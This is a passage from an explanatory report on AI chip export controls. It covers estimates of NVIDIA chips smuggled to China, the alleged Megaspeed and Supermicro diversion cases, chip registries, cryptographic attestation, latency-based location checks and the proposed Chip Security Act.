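The total covers a single data centre or several linked ones. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), linked sites include those that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by putting 400 H100s in each of two buildings and running them as one system.

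A customer might still rent from several unconnected operators. If ten data centres each provided 700 H100s, each would be under the limit, but the customer would have 7,000. If it used all of them for one task, BIS could argue that the sites shared a workload and were linked. But each operator sees only its own part of the work, and an exporter needs a licence only if it knows about the restricted use. The rule requires suppliers to look into who owns a data centre's customers. This helps to identify the company but does not reveal what other operators have rented out.

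*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want to halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. It would ban any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. That limit is about a forty-seventh of the US limit for rented computing.

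The treaty also limits training itself, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10<sup>24</sup> would be illegal. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a group of 16 achieves half of its peak speed, it performs:

16 × 989.5 trillion × 0.5 = 7.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second

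At that rate it would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about 15 days and 10<sup>24</sup> in about four years. A permitted group could therefore carry out a run that needs approval on unmonitored chips, but a prohibited run would take so long that the chips would probably be obsolete by the end.

Many such groups could do much more by working together. One hundred groups of 16 would contain 1,600 H100s and cost about $50 million. If they combined their speed perfectly, they would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 15 days. If slow connections between sites wasted three-quarters of that speed, they would need 58 days. The actual loss would depend on how they split the training run.

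The FLOP limit applies to the whole run, so splitting the run across 100 sites would not make it legal, but inspectors would still have to find it. The chip limit helps them do that only if they count groups of chips that work together as a single group. This is hard to judge from outside, because a room with 16 chips looks much the same whether or not it is exchanging data with 99 other rooms.

Using many groups also raises the violator's chance of being caught, as splitting purchases does. If each of the 100 groups ran an independent 5% risk of discovery, inspectors would almost certainly find at least one, but that would lead them to the others only if they could trace the connections. Scher and colleagues would combine the limit with tracking of newly made chips, searches for existing ones, monitoring of power consumption and protection for whistleblowers. They describe their numbers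 as best guesses.

A fixed limit would also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given AI capability by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and 0.6 after three. A single H100 would then exceed the limit, and ordinary consumer computers eventually would too. Partly for this reason, they propose restricting research on AI algorithms as well as chips, which they acknowledge is controversial.

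## Can totals show how many AI chips have been diverted?

Authorities can enforce limits on chips and data centres only against the holders they know about. Some of NVIDIA's restricted chips have been found in China, and several research groups have tried to estimate how many are there. They have no register of where each chip is, so they work from totals, much as an accountant at a nuclear plant calculates a material balance.

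A nuclear plant has one operator, who measures every term of the material balance. For chips, the receipts may come from customs records and the closing stock from a supplier's visits, and there may be no data on shipments. Chips should otherwise be easier to account for than plutonium, since they come in whole numbers and do not leave residue in pipes.

### A gap of 50,000 chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company founded in 2023, rents out computing on NVIDIA chips in South-East Asia. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites two figures that Bloomberg reported about it. By November 2025 the company had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, worth at least $4.6 billion. NVIDIA had catalogued Megaspeed's servers and racks across its sites, and they were equivalent to about 86,000 processors. If Megaspeed started with none and passed none on, the balance is:

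0 + 136,000 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000 unaccounted for

The gap is 37% of everything the company took in. Epoch AI estimates it at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that 80% of the missing chips were B200s. These belong to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation and are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

Any figure in the balance could be wrong for innocent reasons. The receipts come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, according to Thairath Online, so a server that moved between the two countries might be counted twice. A different set of trade records supports the scale of the imports. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* cites a New York Times finding that Megaspeed's Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing NVIDIA technology between June 2024 and February 2026.

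The zero for shipments is an assumption. Megaspeed could have returned faulty servers or sold some legally to another company in the region, and import records would not show either.

The closing stock leaves the most room for an innocent explanation, because chips may be in transit, at a site that nobody visited, or still in their boxes. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee under oath that some of Megaspeed's chips were uninstalled and boxed. But he added that the company seemed not to want NVIDIA to inspect some of the boxes, according to Malaysiakini's report *Nvidia*. NVIDIA's general counsel therefore put Megaspeed on an internal no-ship list.

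Delays in installing new chips may not explain much of the gap. In a summary of Bloomberg's investigation, Crypto News Navigator wrote that most of the Blackwell chips had arrived more than six months earlier, but that NVIDIA's teams saw only a few thousand of them. That count is hard to reconcile with the total of 86,000 catalogued chips. Blackwells made up more than half of the imports, which leaves fewer than 68,000 older chips, so if all the catalogued chips came from those imports, more than 18,000 must have been Blackwells. The two observations may come from different visits, in which case they are not a single stocktake, and staff could have moved chips between sites in the meantime.

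Megaspeed denies diverting anything. NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties* quotes at length the company's December 2025 reply to Bloomberg, which said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and NVIDIA had all inspected it in the previous six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. That finding is consistent with the gap, because inspectors can find nothing wrong with the chips they see and still not know where the others are. The reply did not include a stock count that would close the gap.

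The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked NVIDIA for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. In November 2026 the two departments said they were investigating possible criminal conduct.

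On 23 November Commerce also put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them US technology. According to the Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), the government will probably refuse most such licences. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, quote the official reason as a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. A large unexplained gap can help to establish such a risk, but a criminal conviction requires evidence of what someone did.

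### Servers that only one country recorded

The same reasoning works between countries. A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear in both Malaysia's export records and China's import records. Comparing the two sets of records is called using mirror trade data.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a comparison of this kind from September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI says the pattern is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

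Smugglers have more reason to lie in Malaysia than in China. Malaysia has required permits for exports of high-performance US AI chips since 2025, whereas selling such chips inside China is not illegal. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers at the country's main airport that had been falsely declared as electric components. If the servers had reached China and been declared accurately there, they would have added to the gap.

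Those servers were worth $12.2 million, or about $407,000 each. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap represents about 7,900 servers.

Legal trade could also produce a gap of this size. China generally records imports by the country where the goods were made, while Malaysia records exports by their expected destination. A server assembled in Malaysia, sold to a distributor in Singapore and resold to China would therefore count as a Malaysian import in China, but not as a Malaysian export to China. Malaysia assembles servers on a large scale. TrendForce (2025) relays a report that Super Micro's plant in Johor alone could produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Even with one server in each rack, 7,900 servers would be less than two months of output at that rate.

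A sale through Singapore could still be smuggling if the server contained restricted chips, but it would be legal if the server held ordinary processors or, until April 2025, NVIDIA's H20s. The customs category for computers does not distinguish these cases, because it covers laptops as well as AI servers, and the two countries may classify the same machine differently. Malaysia's export totals may also leave out goods that only pass through a free-trade zone.

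Import values usually include freight and insurance, and a shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January, but these other explanations are probably too small to account for the gap between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion.

Mirror data can also miss smuggling altogether. If the same false description appears in both countries' records, the two totals agree. If a server goes through Vietnam, comparing Malaysia's records with China's will not reveal it.

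Malaysia's imports are also hard to interpret. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of that equipment may have gone on to China, but Malaysia was also building data centres quickly.

Records of individual shipments avoid part of the problem. C4ADS (2026), a US research organisation that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the documents. Investigators can follow up the specific shipments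 it lists, but the value of those shipments is less than half a per cent of the gap in the mirror data.

### Why nobody can close the balance for the world

In principle, an accountant could subtract the chips in known data centres from all the chips ever made and treat the rest as missing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock is 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate of the amount smuggled to China by the end of 2025 is 660,000.

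By the rule used earlier for plutonium, a loss must be 3.29 times the standard error before a balance can reliably reveal it:

660,000 ÷ 3.29 = 200,600

200,600 ÷ 20 million = 1.0%

So the world's chip accounts would need a standard error of about 1%, the same as the IAEA expects from a plutonium reprocessing plant. No list of the world's data centres is nearly that accurate, and many companies keep secret how many chips they hold. Estimates of smuggling are therefore extrapolated from known cases or from the black market.

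### Scaling up from known cases

Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of smuggled chips, one from the point where chips leave the legal trade (diversion) and one from the point where buyers in China get them (resale). Every smuggled chip has to go through both, so the two totals should roughly agree.

For the diversion estimate, it listed the allegations from 2024 and 2025 that indictments and journalism had made public, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of the H100-equivalents come from two cases, the US indictment of Supermicro employees (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000).

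Epoch AI then reduced these figures, since some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumed that somewhere between none and all of the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips did. It also discounted all the reports by about 20% on average. Finally, it scaled up what was left to allow for smuggling that nobody had discovered:

total smuggled = amount in known cases ÷ share of smuggling that is known

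The median for that share, the detection rate, is about 25%, and the resulting median for the total is 530,000 H100-equivalents. Working backwards, this implies about 132,500 in known cases. (The real calculation draws thousands of random values for each input, so this is only an approximation.) If everything else stays fixed, the assumed detection rate changes the answer as follows:

| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
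|---|---|
| 10% | 1,325,000 |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 221,000 |
| 80% | 166,000 |

Epoch AI's report gives a 90% interval of 10–80% for this rate in its main text, but a range of 10–60% in a note. The difference has a limited effect because both ranges have the same lower end and nearly the same median. Raising the upper end from 60% to 80% reduces the smallest total by about 55,000, whereas lowering the rate from 25% to 10% adds almost 800,000.

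Epoch AI based its estimate of the detection rate on studies of tax evasion, with a detection rate of about 25%, and corporate fraud, with about 33%, rather than on data about chips. It argues that the rate for chips should be higher than for some other illicit goods, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover the earlier deals. But it says it is not possible to tell from the available evidence whether the true rate is closer to 10% or 80%.

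Dividing by a single detection rate also assumes that large and small schemes are equally likely to be detected. At a rate of 25%, there are three undetected chips for every chip in a known case. This is plausible for a broker who sells a few dozen chips a month, but less plausible for a company that imports billions of dollars' worth, since there cannot be many such companies and journalists can find them in customs data. If large schemes are easier to detect, the method overstates the total.

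The figure for Megaspeed strongly affects the estimate for the same reason. The 50,000 missing chips would add about 355,000 H100-equivalents (111,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25) if they all went to China, and nothing if the company is innocent.

### Counting sellers

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores a month later. Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, when less reporting was available.

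Sales per seller are much less certain. Epoch AI mostly assumed that each seller sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when a US ban on the H20 increased demand for smuggled chips. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of chips entered China illegally during that period.

Multiplying the two low figures for 2024 gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ones gives 1.8 million. The middle of each range, in the sense of being the same multiple above the bottom as it is below the top, is about 75 sellers with 1,565 chips each:

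75 × 1,565 = 117,000 chips

Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers of this kind, which raises the figure to about 143,000. This simplified version of the calculation comes close to published estimates for that year.

Over both years, the resale method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The diversion method gave an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI averaged the two, giving the diversion method more weight, and got a median of 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

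The agreement between the methods is encouraging but not strong, because intervals this wide would overlap even if one method were wrong by a factor of two. The methods also share some evidence, since several brokers appear in both sets of cases. Epoch AI cannot tell how many of the chips in the Financial Times report were also in the Supermicro case. The combined interval is narrower partly because averaging random draws cancels some of their spread.

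### Three estimates with shared parts

Two earlier estimates were similar in size. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The CNAS model covered small purchases by shell companies and large ones by cloud companies acting as fronts. The second estimate, for 2025, came from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy.

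Epoch AI's comparison puts them in common units:

| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Much of the disagreement between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI is over which chips were smuggled rather than how many. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 and counts each chip as one H100. Epoch AI converts the same figure to the equivalent of 103,000 H100s, because CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips were older, slower A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI thinks about half the smuggled chips were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed.

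The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk used CNAS's number and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS. New evidence can also change the estimates considerably. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 in response to news of the Supermicro case.

CNAS made one rough check of its own by searching three Chinese online marketplaces. It found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers can easily advertise chips they do not have.

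In July 2025, US officials estimated that about 25,000 restricted NVIDIA chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. This is within CNAS's range for 2024 but well below Epoch AI's, which starts at 66,000 chips for that year alone. The officials may have counted only cases they knew about, or they may have had intelligence the researchers lacked.

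NVIDIA's position has changed. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence of any AI chip* (2025). He argued that systems weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. In his Senate testimony in December 2026, he accepted that smugglers had taken computers with NVIDIA chips into China, but said that a team sent to Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres had found no evidence of smuggling there. He attributed the problem to the customers of NVIDIA's customers' customers. If he is right, NVIDIA's sales totals will be little help in measuring diversion, because each chip goes to a legitimate buyer first.

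### Using a total to decide where to look

Even the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is more than China obtained from all its legal purchases of the H20, which ChinaTalk puts at about 224,000. That is reason enough to spend more on enforcement, so a government choosing a policy doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 400,000 or 700,000.

ChinaTalk's breakdown of the computing power available to China also helps to set priorities:

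| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |

By these median estimates, Chinese companies could use more than twice as much computing power from overseas rentals as from smuggled chips, although the rental figure is the least certain of the four. Stopping all smuggling would not have restricted rentals, the larger source, which is an argument for controls on rented computing like those BIS issued in November 2026.

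Annual totals are a poor guide to whether a new rule has worked. Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips is 64,000 to 419,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 189,000 to 1.29 million for 2025. These intervals are so wide that smuggling could fall by half from one year to the next and the estimates might not show it.

Totals are more useful for choosing whom to audit. A company that cannot account for 37% of its imports deserves a visit before one whose numbers match, and the gap in the mirror data is a reason to check servers leaving Malaysia. The auditor can then ask for sales contracts, open the boxes and do a count at every site on the same day. Delay can make that count harder, though. In Tom's Hardware, *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant suspected of smuggling Nvidia* reports that Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity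 to another company, so an auditor might now have to find out where the servers went before counting them.

To recover a chip or convict a smuggler, investigators need to connect a particular machine to a particular seller. In November 2026, Bloomberg partly traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in Shanghai. A Chinese company had pledged the rack as collateral for a loan, and the filings gave the rack's serial number. Reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it.

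The data centre had ties to a former Megaspeed executive, but Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed had sent the hardware there, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026). The total of 50,000 missing chips does not help settle whether it did, because the total includes no serial numbers to compare with the serial number in Shanghai.

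## What does tracking each AI chip add, and how can it fail?

A chip registry might have shown who bought the rack in Shanghai, because it follows each chip from the factory to the scrapyard.

### What a registry records

A registry gives every chip a unique identity when it is made, then records its owner, its location and each transfer until someone retires it. The entries for one chip might look like this (an invented example):

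| Event | Entry for chip 58213 | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Identity issued | Chip designer |
| First sale | Owner is now a server maker in Taiwan | Designer and server maker |
| Assembly | Installed in server 0417 with seven other chips | Server maker |
| Resale | Owner is now a cloud company, location is a data centre in Johor | Server maker and cloud company |
| Repair | Taken out of server 0417 and returned to the designer | Cloud company and designer |
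| Retirement | Destroyed | Designer and recycling firm |

The buyer and seller both report each sale, so a seller cannot record a sale to a buyer who never received the goods unless that buyer colludes. The assembly entry matters because inspectors in a data centre see servers rather than chips. The last entry needs evidence that the chip no longer works, or someone could record a working chip as scrap and sell it.

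If a tracked chip turned up somewhere it should not be, investigators could start with the last holder in the registry. That holder would have to explain how the chip left their possession, and might have a good explanation, such as a burglary.

Work on verifying AI agreements through chips draws heavily on arms control. An early proposal, Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), recommended that governments start with an incomplete verification system and prepare to close its gaps quickly. A 2025 successor by Baker and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, proposes combining several layers of verification, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cites the 2025 work and argues that export controls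 are a chance to test such methods before a treaty depends on them.

### Chips that nobody registered

Millions of AI chips were in use before anyone proposed a registry, and a US registry would not include chips that Chinese companies design and make in China. A foundry might also make chips for a customer who lies about what the chips are, as TSMC did with the dies that ended up with Huawei.

Whoever runs the registry therefore has to look for undeclared chips by other means. One is a material balance at the factory, which compares the number of identities issued with the number of working chips made. Suppose that a foundry processes 1,000 silicon wafers with room for 60 chips each, and that 80% of the chips work (invented figures):

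1,000 × 60 × 0.8 = 48,000 chips

If the registry contains only 45,000, 3,000 chips may have left unregistered. But the gap could also be explained by 75% of the chips working rather than 80%, so the auditor needs the factory's test records as well as its wafer count. This audit doesn't require serial numbers, and neither does searching outside the factory using electricity data, customs data or reports from whistleblowers.

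### A warehouse full of replicas

A registry can also be wrong about chips that are in it. The best-known example is the case against three people associated with the server maker Supermicro. The account below comes from *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York that summarises the indictment. These are allegations, and the release does not name Supermicro.

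Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, arranged for a company in South-East Asia to order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. The manufacturer shipped servers to Taiwan and on to the buyer, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. At least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone. False documents named the South-East Asian company as the final user.

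In August 2025, the manufacturer's compliance staff came to check the sites where the buyer was supposed to be storing the servers. The real servers were already gone, so the defendants had set out thousands of non-working replicas there. They later used some of the same replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras filmed a broker named Ting-Wei Sun and another man moving labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

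An inspector who counted boxes and compared serial numbers with the sales records would have found no discrepancy in either, because the stickers carried the numbers the inspector expected. Prosecutors call this an attempt to pass the inspection and do not say whether it worked.

Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial was set for 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Chang was still a fugitive at the time. Supermicro is not a defendant and denies knowing about the scheme.

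### Counting megawatts instead

A much cruder check, comparing the buyer's data-centre capacity with its order, pointed to the problem. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company. US officials say NVIDIA should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space its servers would need. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation.

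The officials' figure is easy to test roughly. The servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026 were worth about $407,000 each. At that price:

$2.5 billion ÷ $407,000 = about 6,100 servers

Assuming each server draws 15 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the servers together need about 92 megawatts. A buyer who cannot say where that much power is coming from probably isn't running them.

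Replicas and moved stickers do not defeat an aggregate check like this one. But the check does not show where the servers went, and it works only for large quantities. Fifty diverted servers would need less than one megawatt, and nobody would notice a shortfall that small in a large data centre.

NVIDIA rejects the officials' criticism, saying that a start-up's plans to grow in a friendly country are no reason for suspicion and that owning the servers helps such companies raise money for data-centre space. That is a fair point about a company that has placed one large order and is still building, but it is less convincing after more than a year of orders, when the buyer should be able to show a building site or a power contract. Still, the officials made their criticism after the arrests, and it isn't known how many honest start-ups would have failed the same test.

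### Asking the chip to identify itself

Real chips can also carry false labels. In a separate case, prosecutors in Texas allege that workers in US warehouses replaced NVIDIA's labels on real chips with labels naming a fake company, "SANDKYAN", according to EIN Presswire's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. This trick and the use of real labels on replicas both work because a label can be separated from the thing it identifies.

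Cryptography can tie the identity to the chip more firmly. At the factory, the chip receives a secret key that is never supposed to leave it. The registry stores a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them. A check then has three steps:

1. The inspector sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the result.
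3. The inspector uses the public key to confirm that only that chip could have signed it.

An empty case cannot give the right answer, and replaying an earlier answer fails because the random number is different each time. NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips already support a form of this check, called attestation, in the company's monitoring software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that attestation can confirm that components are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration.

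Such a test could have exposed the fraud in the warehouse, whereas no number of label checks would have. If every server was a replica, switching on any one of them and requesting a signature would have been enough. Even if half had been genuine, testing five at random would have given a 97% chance of finding a fake.

If the key has stayed secret, a valid signature proves that somebody can reach a working chip that holds it. That chip may not be in the box in front of the inspector, because a box with a network connection might forward the question to a chip elsewhere. An inspector in the room can disconnect the network, but one who checks remotely needs another way to tell where the answer came from.

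### Measuring distance with a clock

No signal travels faster than light. If a computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the question and times the answer, the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back. Light covers about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum, so for a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

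0.010 × 300,000 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which brings the limit down to about 1,000 kilometres for an ordinary internet connection. The other limits follow in the same way:

| Round trip | Limit at the speed of light | Limit in fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | 200 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
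| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | 4,000 km |

The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables do not run in straight lines and both the routers and the chip take time to respond.

The maximum delay that rules out a location depends on how far that location is from the server. Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a chip that responds to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds cannot be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. Bangkok is only about 800 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip in part of southern China could respond to a Bangkok server within 10 milliseconds. Ruling out China from Bangkok would require a response within about 5.3 milliseconds. Near a border, the server may need to be in the same city as the chip.

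Someone can make a chip look further away by delaying its answer, but nobody can make a signal from a distant chip arrive sooner than physics allows. A quick answer is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the landmark server, provided that the key is secure and the server is where it is supposed to be.

A slow reply reveals little about where a chip is. A chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 40 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore because the network is busy, and that delay would show only that the chip is within 6,000 kilometres of the server, an area that includes all of China. The server can ask many times and use the shortest delay, which is the least affected by congestion. Using several landmark servers also helps, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

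The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, compared the available methods and found this method the most promising. According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, it could probably work on existing chips with software alone, and would be more useful combined with a central registry. The registry records where the chip should be, and the delay shows whether it could be there.

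### When a chip does not answer

A chip cannot reply without power. Avellar points out that the delay method gives limited visibility before installation, while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The Supermicro servers allegedly disappeared at this stage.

A chip may fail to respond to a landmark server for many innocent reasons. It may be broken or still in its box, as NVIDIA said some of Megaspeed's were, or its owner may keep it off the internet for security. It may also be running in China behind a connection that blocks the server's requests. The server receives no response in any of these cases, so its records can't show which one applies.

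Even so, the silent chips are a much better place to look than the whole stock. Suppose that a registry covers 100,000 chips, that 2,000 of them do not answer, and that smugglers have taken 500 of those (invented figures). A random check misses the smuggled chips 99.5% of the time in the whole stock, but only 75% of the time among the silent ones. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is therefore:

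| Where the inspector looks | Chips to choose from | Missing chips among them | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stock | 100,000 | 500 | 598 |
| Silent chips only | 2,000 | 500 | 11 |

So an imperfect location test can cut the inspector's work by a factor of more than 50. Avellar suggests roughly this use, with the test as a first line of detection that triggers a video call or a visit when something looks wrong. The reduction depends on smuggled chips being unable to pass the test, because otherwise the inspector would be searching in the wrong place.

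The rules also have to set a deadline for bringing a chip back online or showing it to an inspector after it stops reporting. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave the chip on the list of those waiting for repair indefinitely.

### NVIDIA's own tracking software

In December 2025, NVIDIA introduced monitoring software now called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program on their servers that collects data about the chips and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud service. The software estimates the chips' location partly from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

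NVIDIA's monitoring software was entirely voluntary at first. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to take part. NVIDIA also did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software.

That changed in November 2026, when cloud companies in South-East Asia reportedly had to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings better access to scarce chips. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that all non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, would have to use the software. It will let NVIDIA verify the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA also plans physical inspections after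 delivery.

The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Even if each were a B200, that would be about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or little more than 1% of the world's stock. NVIDIA has not said when the requirement takes effect, exactly how it will verify locations during an audit, or what the penalty for refusing will be. The software also runs on the customer's own machines. That is fine for an honest customer with a large inventory, but its effectiveness against a dishonest one depends largely on whether NVIDIA would stop deliveries over missing data.

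A government may also want to know who is using a chip, which its location doesn't show. A chip in Malaysia can be where it should be and pass every test described here while a company in China rents it. BIS has separate rules on remote access for this reason.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been working on the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the bill in the House of Representatives in May 2025, and Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

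Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version for the annual defence bill on 28 June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism has to allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country such as China. The text allows four kinds:

| Method | What it involves | Where it is weak |
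|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | Someone periodically counts or inspects the chips at the approved site | Replicas can pass if the auditor only reads labels |
| Attestation by a trusted company | A US-based company, its subsidiary or another approved firm confirms that it can account for all the chips | Depends on the company's honesty and its control of the site |
| Location by signal | The chip answers a trusted landmark server | Chips that are switched off do not answer |
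| Anything else that works | The department must find that it gives significant confidence | Depends on what the department accepts |

(The "attestation" in the table is a statement by a company, unlike the cryptographic kind described above.) The department may choose different methods for different regions and companies. An American firm that runs its own data centre in Norway might only have to sign a statement, while an unknown reseller near the Chinese border might need chips that report their location.

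The text also allows, but does not require, the department to record each exported chip's location and current user, which would amount to a registry. The department could demand this information from anyone in the supply chain. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the registry should be compulsory because it would help with both current enforcement and verifying a future treaty.

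Rehman, who says she has no legal background, also objects that the audits are "periodic" rather than unannounced. The Supermicro allegations support her, since they describe men in the warehouse having time to prepare the replicas before the inspector came. The department could still require surprise visits in its regulations, because the wording allows them.

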